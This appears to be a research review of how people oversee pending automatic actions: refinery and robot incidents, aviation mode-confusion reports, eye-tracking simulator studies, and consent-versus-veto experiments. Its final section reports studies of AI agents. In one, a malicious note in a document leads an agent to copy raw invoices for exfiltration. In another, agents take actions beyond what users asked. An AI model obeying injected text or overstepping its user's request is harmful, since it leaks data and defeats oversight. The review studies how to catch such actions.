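- At a refinery in 2011, staff mistakenly scheduled a full tank for filling. The alarm sounded, but newly installed sensors on neighbouring tanks were giving constant false alarms, and the operator did not pick out the real one. About 1,000 cubic metres of fuel oil overflowed.

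In the first case the operator's input removed an automatic stop, much as a pilot's input can cancel a level-off, and in the second the repair was the trigger. More than half of the accidents in the sample happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. The ministry says that designers tend to neglect these phases and that it is quite common for an automatic safety shutdown to turn a minor incident into a serious accident.

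### Machines that start again

Restarts are a particular danger for people who work close to machinery. A robot stopped by a jammed part may be set to resume once a sensor detects that the way is clear. A worker who reaches in and frees the part can meet that condition, and the robot then completes its cycle with the worker inside its range. Because the victim triggers the pending action, there may be no time between trigger and injury. The veto window is the period before anyone reaches in, when somebody could still cut the power.

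To count such deaths, researchers need to know what the machine was doing just before it moved. A record that a worker was caught in machinery does not show whether a robot was in the middle of its cycle or standing still but ready to move, or whether a sensor, a timer or a colleague at the controls started it. These cases call for different precautions, even though the injuries may be identical.

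### A hundred altitude deviations

Pilots' reports contain more of this detail, because the writers usually explain what they were doing and what they expected. The main American collection is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues (1993), in *Altitude Deviations*, took 100 of its reports about aircraft that had strayed from their assigned altitude. Half came from crews of conventional aircraft and half from crews of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays and flight management computers. The researchers gave each report up to five contributing factors from a standard form. The following are some of the results:

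| Factor | Conventional (50 reports) | Glass cockpit (50 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem programming the flight management computer | 0 | 14 |
| Inexperience with the automation | 3 | 15 |
| Crew not monitoring the autopilot | 6 | 10 |
| Cross-checks not done | 8 | 13 |
| Automatic altitude capture cancelled by accident | 1 | 4 |
| Controller missed an error when the pilot repeated an instruction | 21 | 12 |

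The fault in the fifth row, which also appeared in simulator sessions and model checking, affected airline crews in service and was a factor in 5% of the sample. The table does not show that glass cockpit aircraft strayed more often, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind.

One report shows how a crew can miss a cancelled action. An aircraft was descending to 15,000 feet, where the autopilot would level off. The captain made a mistake while programming a holding pattern, and the aircraft began to turn left, which both pilots noticed at once. The captain disconnected the autopilot to stop the turn, but neither pilot noticed that this also cancelled the level-off. An alert sounded at about 14,600 feet, but the captain took it for the routine signal that comes before the target altitude. The first officer corrected him at 14,500 feet.

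Palmer and colleagues conclude that people quickly notice an unexpected event, but are much slower to notice when an expected event does not happen, especially if it was not due immediately. People may therefore notice a pending action that executes wrongly, but are slower to notice one that has disappeared, because nothing happens until it is due, and often nothing obvious happens then either.

### Fifty cases of mode confusion

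The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008) used a larger set of reports to look for gaps in airlines' policies. The team, a joint effort of the US government and the aviation industry, searched four databases for keywords and found about 1,700 records. It reviewed 1,100 of them and kept 480, all from ASRS. Experts from airlines and manufacturers then picked 50 for detailed study.

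The team compared each crew's actions with recommended practices. One of these was to monitor the aircraft's status, including the mode annunciator. This practice applied to 37 of the cases, and the team judged that the crew had not followed it in 29 of them. In nearly every case, the crew did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct it.

Crossing restrictions, which require an aircraft to pass a certain point at a given altitude, set off 8 of the 50 events, more than any other cause the team listed. In one case, an Airbus crew had programmed the computer to cross a point at 13,000 feet. During the descent, an instructor showed a new captain how to select different approaches to the runway. Each change of runway or approach made the computer delete the crossing altitude. The annunciator still displayed the right modes because the aircraft was following its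 programmed path, but that path no longer included the restriction. The crew missed the altitude by more than 4,000 feet, although the instructor knew that such changes deleted the restriction and regularly warned new pilots about it.

The experts' ratings of the crews are less reliable than the accounts of the incidents, because the experts had to judge from a few paragraphs whether a pilot had looked at a display, and they already knew that the flight had gone wrong. Some pilots never learned the cause themselves. A Boeing 757 crew checked that their aircraft had begun its descent correctly, looked away for about 20 seconds, and found it almost level and too high. The restriction was still in the computer, and even after landing, the crew could not explain what had happened.

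### Why these counts are not rates

None of these databases can show how often people miss a pending action, because they contain hardly any of the actions that went well. In Dutcher and colleagues' study, 295 pharmacist interventions led to a new order. If 1,000 stop orders had come due in that period, at least about 30% would have needed renewal, but the minimum would be only about 3% if 10,000 had come due. A 30% rate would be a reason to abolish the stop orders, while a 3% rate might justify keeping them with better notices.

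The same problem affects trends. In the French data, the average number of accidents involving automated control tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that more factories had adopted centralised control, in which case the total could have risen even if each system had become safer. Chemical plants account for 54% of the accidents, but France has many of them and they are highly automated. The ministry also warns that some industries report more fully than others and that inspectors watch the most hazardous sites more closely.

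Voluntary reports have a further bias because the people involved decide whether to write them. Palmer and colleagues explain that pilots who report to ASRS receive limited immunity from penalties, which for an altitude deviation can include a fine or a suspended licence. A pilot has a strong reason to report a deviation that a controller may have seen, and less reason to report a strange mode change that had no consequences. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an American aviation official said in 2014 that altitude deviations had been the most reported item in pilots' voluntary reporting programmes for a decade. They may well be common, but they are also easy to recognise, and pilots who don't report them risk a penalty.

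Air traffic controllers also watch for altitude deviations. NASA ASRS's *Crossing-Restriction Altitude Deviations on SIDs and STARs* (1997) found that flight crews detected 53% of the errors it studied and controllers 41%. Without controllers, some of those errors might never have entered the database. No equivalent outside observer watches for a patient's lapsed antibiotic. Aviation therefore probably looks worse than medicine in one respect because its mistakes are more likely to be noticed.

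Like company post-mortems, these databases rarely include bad actions that a supervisor cancelled in time, and they leave out harm that nobody connected with an automatic change. They mostly contain cases that people missed at first and understood later.

### No category for a missed pending action

Even a complete database would be hard to search, because none of these studies has a category for a pending action that nobody noticed. Such events end up under headings that also cover other things:

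| Source | Where such an event would appear | What else appears there |
|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues | Gap in antibiotic treatment | Gaps in which staff remembered the renewal but approval came late |
| French Ministry of Ecology | Perception or interpretation error | Missed or misread signs of the current state |
| Palmer and colleagues | Autopilot not monitored, or altitude capture cancelled | Any other lapse in watching the autopilot |
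| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Failure to monitor mode annunciations | Missed changes that had already taken effect |

This makes the problem look smaller and more scattered than it may be. A hospital might respond to a lapsed antibiotic with better reminders, and a factory to an overflowing tank with more training, without either recognising that nobody had been watching a pending action. It also means that to count these events, researchers have to reread the original narratives, many of which do not say when an indicator first appeared or who could have seen it.

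Computer records could fill part of this gap. Ordering systems normally store when a drug stopped and when somebody ordered it again. A hospital could therefore calculate the share of automatic stops after which a doctor restarted the same drug within a day or two. Some restarts would be changes of mind, and the figure would miss every patient whose drug nobody restarted, but it would not depend on anyone filing a report. After the crash near Amsterdam, flight data similarly revealed altimeter faults that pilots had not reported.

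## Simulator experiments on whether people notice automatic changes

In a flight simulator, researchers know about every automatic change, so they can calculate what share pilots miss, which they cannot do from incident databases. Most of these experiments use eye tracking, in which cameras record where a pilot looks. A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one spot, long enough that the pilot could have read what is there.

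### Twenty pilots and a descent that did not begin

*Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports the central experiment, and *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions, and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation.

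One event involved a deferred action, the automatic descent of a 747. In a mode labelled VNAV PTH, the aircraft begins descending at a point calculated by the flight computer. During the cruise, the pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude, which cancelled the pending descent by switching the autopilot to a similar mode, VNAV ALT. In that mode, the aircraft stays level unless the pilot takes an extra step. The only sign of the change was a different label on the mode annunciator.

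*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label but done nothing about it, and seven either never looked at it or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed level and did not understand why.

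The researchers also made the annunciator show a false mode three times, for several minutes each time. The modes were real but did not belong in that phase of the flight.

| Change | Pilots who looked at the label | Pilots who corrected it or called it out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic descent cancelled | At least 9 of the 16 who did not correct it | 4 of 20 |
| False mode during the climb | 11 of 20 | 0 |
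| False mode early in the descent | 10 of 20 | 1 |
| False mode later in the descent | 10 of 20 | 0 |

Pilots therefore looked at a false mode on 31 occasions and called it out once. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the false labels had no effect on the aircraft, so a pilot who read one and then checked the speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong. The cancelled descent is better evidence because its label was correct and the change it showed affected the flight.

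The experiment also included many ordinary mode changes. Pilots did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds after 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of the automatic changes they probably expected, and 40% of the automatic changes they were less likely to expect. They looked least often after the changes in the last group, but the differences are small for a sample of 20.

In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, Sarter (2024) adds that the pilots spent only 2.5% of their scanning time on the annunciator. Their average glance at it lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. They preferred instruments that showed what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude. Those instruments give no sign of a pending action.

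### Calling out a change without looking at it

Many airlines require pilots to look at each mode change and then say it aloud, so that both pilots know about it. In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (2006), Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tested whether crews do this. Six two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles for the second flight. The 12 flights produced 521 mode changes.

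Mumaw and colleagues report that the crews made only 146 call-outs, and that in 114 of these the pilot had not looked at the annunciator first. The pilots mentioned another 44 changes less formally. If each remark concerned a different change, the pilots said nothing about 331 changes, or 64% of the total.

A pilot who has just pressed a button knows which mode should follow and can announce it from memory. The other pilot may take this as confirmation of what the autopilot did, although it only shows what the first pilot intended. Similarly, an office worker could report that a deletion has been cancelled because they clicked "cancel".

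Eye-tracking data were available for 418 of the changes. Pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47% of these changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They did not look at it within 20 seconds of the remaining 40%. This is close to the result for the 747 pilots. Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between changes made by pilots and those made by the automation.

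The 40% figure is for individual pilots, not crews. The flying pilot checked 56% of the changes and the monitoring pilot checked 65%, so at most 35% of the changes were missed by both. If the pilots checked independently, both would have missed about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35).

However, two pilots may not look independently. *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, both pilots looked less at the attitude display and more at the horizontal position display. The monitoring pilot's attention paralleled the flying pilot's instead of complementing it, and Jarvis warns that this can give both pilots the same weak points. He did not measure responses to mode changes, so his results do not show where the true figure lies between 15% and 35%.

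Other evidence suggests that the two roles differ more than this. Sarter found that pilots do divide the displays between them during take-offs and go-arounds. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that monitoring pilots took in the scene more broadly, while flying pilots concentrated on particular instruments. A program could identify a pilot's role from 30 seconds of eye movements with about 97% accuracy. A second person may therefore add some protection, but less than if the two people's checks were independent.

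### NASA's experiments with later cockpits

In interviews reported by AeroSafety World (2010), pilots named mode changes as a frequent source of errors, and one described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" while it was changing modes. Eye-tracking data from simulated flights do not show this extra care. Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck* covers more than 230 simulated approaches that ten airline crews flew in 2013, in a cockpit resembling that of a Boeing 787. The crews looked at the annunciator slightly less often in the five seconds before and after a mode change than during the rest of the flight.

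In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, Dill, Young and colleagues describe another experiment, which NASA ran in 2016 with 11 crews. One scenario reproduced the altimeter fault from the Turkish Airlines accident near Amsterdam. At about 1,600 feet, the autopilot and autothrottle switched to landing modes. The only indicators were the annunciator and a small figure for the height.

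Eight of the 11 flying pilots looked at the annunciator within five seconds, but on five flights the monitoring pilot took more than 18 seconds. All the crews switched off some of the automation, though several took 30 to 60 seconds. On one flight, the monitoring pilot looked after two seconds and studied the annunciator for another 11 seconds, and the aircraft stayed fairly steady. On another, the flying pilot glanced at the annunciator, but neither pilot mentioned the change. The monitoring pilot first looked after 35 seconds, and the aircraft pitched up and down much more.

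In two other scenarios, the autothrottle disconnected and the aircraft began to lose speed. The usual warning tone did not sound, but the displays still showed the disconnection. The disconnection occurred either while the crew was flying a holding pattern or just after a controller had asked for a change of runway. The last two columns of this table combine both pilots' looks at the airspeed indicator, counting only those longer than a second.

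| Situation | Flights | Average time losing speed | Speed lost | Looks at the airspeed | Average interval between looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding pattern | 5 | 75 seconds | 9 to 84 knots | 51 | 7.4 seconds |
| Runway change | 4 | 22 seconds | 10 to 39 knots | 20 | 4.4 seconds |

On the worst flight, the two pilots looked at the correctly displayed airspeed 16 times in just under two minutes while it fell by 84 knots. The monitoring pilot then told the other to watch the speed, and a stall warning sounded briefly. In the runway scenario, crews were already worried about flying too slowly, which may explain why they looked more often and reacted sooner. Differences in starting speed and workload between the two situations may also have contributed.

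### Where the results differ

The experiments consistently show that pilots miss many changes on the annunciator, but their measurements of how much time pilots spend looking at it differ. The 747 pilots spent 2.5% of their scanning time on it. In a 1999 study by Huettig and colleagues, which Sarter reviews, the flying pilots of four Airbus A340 crews spent 4.7%. In NASA's 2013 experiment, at least one pilot was looking at it for about 12% of the flight.

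Part of the gap comes from counting two pilots instead of one, and NASA studied approaches instead of whole flights. But NASA's monitoring pilots looked at the annunciator every 4.1 seconds on average, and its flying pilots every 9.5 seconds. At those rates, pilots would rarely leave a change unchecked for 20 seconds, yet Björklund's pilots did so 40% of the time. Either the groups behaved very differently or some eye trackers measured gaze position inaccurately. The annunciator is a narrow strip beside other instruments, and Mumaw and colleagues question whether eye tracking is precise enough for such small areas.

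Diez and colleagues (2001) avoided this problem by testing memory. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered the altitude, airspeed and position well. They often knew that an automatic mode was on but not which one, and they did worst on the vertical navigation modes, which include VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT. Five pilots are too few to give a reliable rate, but their confusion matches what happened to the 747 pilots.

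Pilots can also know the current mode and still be wrong about what it will do next. Aviation Today describes a test by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in which 18 Airbus A320 pilots had to abandon a landing from below 100 feet. Below that height, the autothrottle disconnects and the same lever position commands full thrust. Only one pilot avoided flying too fast for the extended flaps, and he did it by switching off all the automation. The researchers chose scenarios they knew were counterintuitive, so the test does not measure how often pilots are wrong in general.

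### Change blindness

People may miss such changes for several psychological reasons. One is change blindness, the failure to notice a change that happens during an interruption or while the eyes are elsewhere. In an experiment by Simons and Levin (1998), a researcher stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different person took the researcher's place behind the door. About half of the pedestrians kept giving directions without noticing.

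People normally notice a change because the movement attracts their attention. If they miss the movement, they have to compare what they see with what they remember, and most people don't memorise details they don't expect to need. The 747's annunciator puts a green box around a new mode for 10 seconds. A pilot who looks once the box has gone has to remember the old label to recognise that the mode is new. Dill and Young make the same point about the pilots in their experiment.

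A list of pending actions has this weakness too. If a deletion date moves from 30 June to 3 June, someone who opens the list the next day sees a plausible date. Highlighting what has changed since that person's last visit would remove the need to remember the earlier date. A highlight that disappears after a fixed time helps only those who look soon enough.

People can also miss something while looking straight at it because their attention is on another task, an effect called inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration (Simons and Chabris, 1999), viewers followed part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit walking through it. Dill and Young suspect the same effect in 28 approaches on which another aircraft moved into the crew's path. On 13 of them, neither pilot mentioned the conflict while it was developing on the navigation display.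 At least one pilot was looking at that display about 27% of the time, usually for three or four seconds at a time.

### Vigilance when little happens

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited goes back to experiments that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about one in six of these double steps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Mumaw and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Warm and colleagues that found an earlier decline, within 15 minutes, in people who were not interrupted.

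Pilots cope with long periods of monitoring partly by thinking about something else. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied why pilots fail to make routine call-outs and found that their minds sometimes wander to a holiday or a family matter. The pilots seemed to have some control over this, and may be able to concentrate when they expect a short, important monitoring period. Telling supervisors in advance when an action is due could therefore help even those who cannot stay alert all day.

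The flight simulator experiments provide little direct evidence about this mechanism. The 747 pilots had about ten special events in an hour, far more than most supervisors of scheduled actions would see. Brief glances, competing tasks and gaps in knowledge are more likely than boredom to explain what the pilots missed. Somebody who reviews a list of automatic deletions for months without finding a mistake is closer to the situation Mackworth studied, although his tests lasted hours rather than months.

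### Remembering to check later

A supervisor who learns of a deferred action early often has to return to it later. Remembering to do this at the right time without a reminder requires what psychologists call time-based prospective memory. In Ceci and Bronfenbrenner's *Don't forget to take the cupcakes out of the oven* (1985), children played a video game and had to remember to take cupcakes out after 30 minutes, while the researchers counted how often the children looked at a clock.

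At home, many children checked the time often in the first few minutes, then rarely, then more and more often as the set time approached. The early checks seem to have helped them judge how fast time was passing, so they could then concentrate on the game. Checking often made sense in the last few minutes, when a mistake would have mattered more.

This strategy depends on knowing the deadline. If a pending action has no visible time, as is always the case with armed actions, a supervisor cannot tell whether it is minutes from running and can only keep checking at a constant rate or stop checking. Suppose a supervisor can check six times an hour and an action can still be stopped during the two minutes before it runs. One well-timed check is enough if the supervisor knows when the action will run, but checks spaced ten minutes apart have only a 20% chance of falling within those two minutes.

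Knowing when an automatic action is due is not enough if people believe they have nothing to remember. The 747 pilots could find out where the descent should begin, but they expected the autopilot to start it. They had no task of their own at that point, so they had no reason to check more often as it approached. A supervisor who relies on an automatic action needs to know when it is due and needs a reminder to confirm that it is still pending.

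### What eye tracking can and cannot measure

Eye tracking is most useful for showing that somebody did not look. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, argue that a pilot who never looked directly at a label was probably unaware of it. However, people can notice movement at the edge of their vision, such as a quickly changing altitude or the other pilot reaching for a control.

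A fixation, by contrast, does not show that the pilot took anything in, since the pilot may be listening to a radio message or thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman also note that a pilot can read a label correctly and still not know what it implies. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing could have misread the label, or read it without knowing that the aircraft would stay level. Eye tracking cannot distinguish these explanations, but misreading calls for a clearer label, while not knowing what the label implies calls for better training or a simpler design.

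Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. Researchers can ask pilots to describe what they notice, hide a display and ask what it showed, or test whether they know how a mode behaves. Asking questions after the flight interrupts pilots less but depends more on memory. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the best measure may be whether the pilot takes the right action, since this normally requires seeing and understanding the information.

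That measure works less well for pending actions, because the right response to most of them is to do nothing. A supervisor who reads a list of scheduled changes and correctly lets them all proceed responds the same way as one who never opened the list. To tell these supervisors apart, an experiment would have to include some harmful actions or ask people what is about to happen.

### Strange events and ordinary flights

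Pilots in a simulator may ignore something odd because they take it for a quirk of the simulation. Dill and Young considered this explanation for the aircraft that moved into their crews' path. Crews noticed the aircraft on nearly every flight in one of the three scenarios but on only one of seven flights in another, which they may have regarded as normal. The same explanation could apply to the false modes in the 747 experiment.

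Pilots can also be more alert in a simulator than usual, because they expect something to go wrong. In one experiment that Sarter reviews, researchers told 12 Airbus A320 pilots during a break that a malfunction would follow. The pilots then looked mainly at the aircraft systems display, and less at the flight and navigation displays they had favoured. Crews on ordinary flights get no such warning, so they could miss more than crews in a simulator.

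Neither problem seriously affects the finding that pilots left 31% to 40% of mode changes unchecked for 20 seconds. Most of these were routine changes that pilots see on every flight. But leaving a change unchecked is often harmless. Dill and Young saw no significant effect on safety from the mode changes their crews seemed to miss. In another study, of 12 crews, some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at a particular instrument, but the researchers found no overall effect on performance.

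Observations from airline flights are consistent with the call-out experiment. The FAA (2016) reports that cockpit observers often saw crews miss mode call-outs, or deliberately omit them when busy. Airlines told the agency that calling out every change added to crews' workload and could be counterproductive when the change was normal and expected. Berman and Dismukes (2010) recorded 194 deviations in the use of checklists at three airlines. In 48 of them, pilots did not correctly follow a procedure for setting the controls from memory and then checking them against the list.

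These observations confirm that crews skip checks on real flights, but they do not show how many changes the crews failed to notice. An observer can hear whether a pilot makes a call-out, but cannot reliably see whether the pilot has glanced at a small label. In the Amsterdam to London experiment, pilots often looked at a change without calling it out and called out changes without looking, so counting missing call-outs is a poor substitute for eye tracking.

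## Experiments on warnings, consent and time to veto

Management by consent removes the danger of an unread message, but it protects people only if the approver notices bad proposals, and airline pilots in one experiment often failed to notice them.

### Approving a descent without seeing the conflict

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances (air traffic control instructions, such as a new altitude). The automation needed the pilots' consent to carry out the clearances. Every descent contained a conflict that gave the pilots a reason to refuse or step in, but they often missed it, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

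Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself makes no sense, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is reasonable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out differently. The pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and most often missed them when the automation did more than they expected. Someone who approves a descent will look for signs of a descent and has little reason to check whether the same command has changed something else.

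*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots used a system that loaded clearances directly into the flight computer and autopilot panel, so they didn't have to enter them by hand. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them began looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering an altitude by hand is slower, but the pilot has to think about the number before the aircraft acts on it.

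Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The finding about low trust is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervisors who distrust automation check it more carefully.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most favoured management by consent, in which the automation asks before acting, mainly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. Management by consent works less well under time pressure, but management by exception gives a hurried pilot no extra time to find the conflict.

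### Consent and veto with four drones

Direct comparisons of consent and exception come mainly from simulations in which one person supervises several drones. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* summarises two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones. Consent produced the best performance and awareness in the first study, but there was no difference in the second.

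Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment had 12 participants, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to attack targets at scheduled times. Groups of three people used different versions of the schedule:

- a text table
- a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

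With the first three versions, the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves. Each operator completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. In the quieter session, performance did not differ significantly between the versions. In the busier one, operators performed significantly worse with the version that made recommendations than with the other three, which produced about equal results. Cummings and Mitchell treat that version as the closest to management by consent, but it gave advice about the schedule and did not ask permission to act, so its poor result is little evidence about consent.

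Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message during the mission, but the drone's plan still included the attack. An operator using the veto version then had to connect that message with a red box that appeared 30 seconds before firing. Across all versions, participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones.

Cummings and Mitchell suspect that users of the veto version became complacent, because they made more of these errors than users of either timeline without automatic firing. The evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant, each group had only three people, and the operators with the text table also made more errors, although they fired the weapons themselves. Revalidation would have addressed the problem more directly, since the computer could have checked each target against the latest orders before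 firing.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, with 41 participants. Each flew four five-minute missions in which four drones searched for people and classified them as friendly, neutral or enemy. The drones missed two targets on each mission and, when they did the classifying, mislabelled two more. In the last condition, called "veto", the software acted first and people could correct it only afterwards, so they had no veto window in the sense used here.

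| Measure | Person classifies alone | Software advises | Software acts after consent | Software acts, person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last two conditions did significantly better than the first two on accuracy, workload and stress, but did not differ significantly from each other. However, people supervised the software less effectively when it had already acted, correcting fewer of the targets it had mislabelled and finding fewer of the targets it had missed.

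Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight because it includes everything the software gets right. By the paper's counts, the drones found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 correctly, so a person who did nothing in the last condition would have scored about 85%. The actual average was 88.5%, or only about one more correct target per mission, out of the four that the drones missed or mislabelled. The researchers also excluded six people with unusually high or low trust scores, but such a study needs to include supervisors who trust the software too much.

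Consent therefore works modestly better for catching the software's mistakes, but does not consistently improve overall performance. The experiments do not show whether a real veto window works better than consent when the workload is high, because only Cummings and Mitchell's version had one, and only three people used it.

### Making mode changes easier to see

Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, tried to improve the display that pilots use to supervise the automation. They added a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading when a mode controlling it became active. Because pilots already watch these figures, the border makes them less dependent on the abbreviations at the top of the screen.

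Twenty participants, with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched a recorded Boeing 777 approach with and without the borders. They had to call out mode changes as well as every change of 10 knots in speed or 100 feet in altitude. They called out an average of 3.5 mode changes without the borders and 4.8 with them, a large effect of about 1.2 standard deviations. The published sequence contains six label changes. If each counted once, the share they called out rose from about 58% to 80%.

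The participants did not have to fly the aircraft, and the researchers had told them to watch for mode changes. The researchers tested whether participants noticed a change, not whether they knew what it meant. The border marks a mode that is already active, so it gives no warning of an armed action.

*The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes* (Li, White and colleagues, 2016) tested moving the mode annunciator to the glareshield, the panel below the windscreen where pilots select autopilot modes. Nineteen pilots and engineers flew short approaches in a Boeing 747 simulator, nine with the annunciator in its usual position and ten with it in the new one. Fixations on the annunciator averaged 279 milliseconds in the new position, compared with 337 in the usual one, and participants' pupils were smaller, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower workload.

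These results are much less convincing than those for the green border. Fixation times varied so widely within each group that a 58-millisecond gap could easily be due to chance. The paper calls the difference significant in one passage but only a trend in another. Participants looked at the annunciator about equally often in both positions. A shorter fixation may mean the label was easier to read, but it does not show that people caught more changes.

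### Showing what will happen next

Unlike these cockpit displays, the timelines in the drone experiment showed future actions, up to 15 minutes ahead. People using the plain timeline did not perform significantly better than those using the text table, even though the timeline made it easier to compare the drones' schedules. With only three people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

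The timeline with predictions made performance worse. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested postponing some attacks. In the busier session, operators spent too much time trying to perfect the later schedule and neglected problems that already needed attention. They also trusted predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead as much as those for the next five minutes, although the later ones were much less certain.

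*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* reports mixed results from two experiments with scheduling displays. Recommendations about one part of the schedule worked better than displays meant to summarise all of it. A list of pending deletions could similarly distract its reader if it gave next year's entries the same prominence as tonight's.

### Approving what an AI agent proposes

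Recent experiments test whether people can judge an AI agent's request from the prompt they see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reader knows what came before. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

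Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. They used one of four prompts:

| Contents of the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
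| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and organising them around the consequence reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero. For harmful requests that depended on a link across several steps, people approved seven out of 30 with either prompt.

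Deferred actions have the same problem, because the reason for a scheduled change is often something that happened weeks earlier. A prompt such as "delete project files tonight" leaves out both that reason and whatever has happened to the project since.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic monitor that tracked where the data in each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions just before they ran, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. That agent carried out fewer harmful actions with this check, which is a form of revalidation, than with any of the prompts, but the two tests used different cases, so their results are not directly comparable.

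*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of overseeing an AI agent among 113 people without a software background. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on an AI model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

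The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that had to approve every action, and 14.5 points fewer than automatic review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study shows that postponing a decision until a prompt appears does not guarantee that somebody will examine it then. It does not show why people with rules approved more, because the three arrangements differed in several ways.

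The timing of prompts matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Asking for confirmation during the task reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with asking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can stop a mistake before later steps build on it, but it does not replace revalidation.

It can be hard to tell from such experiments whether somebody approved. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched recordings of an agent using websites. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. As with management by exception, people who let it continue may have agreed or may not have been paying attention.

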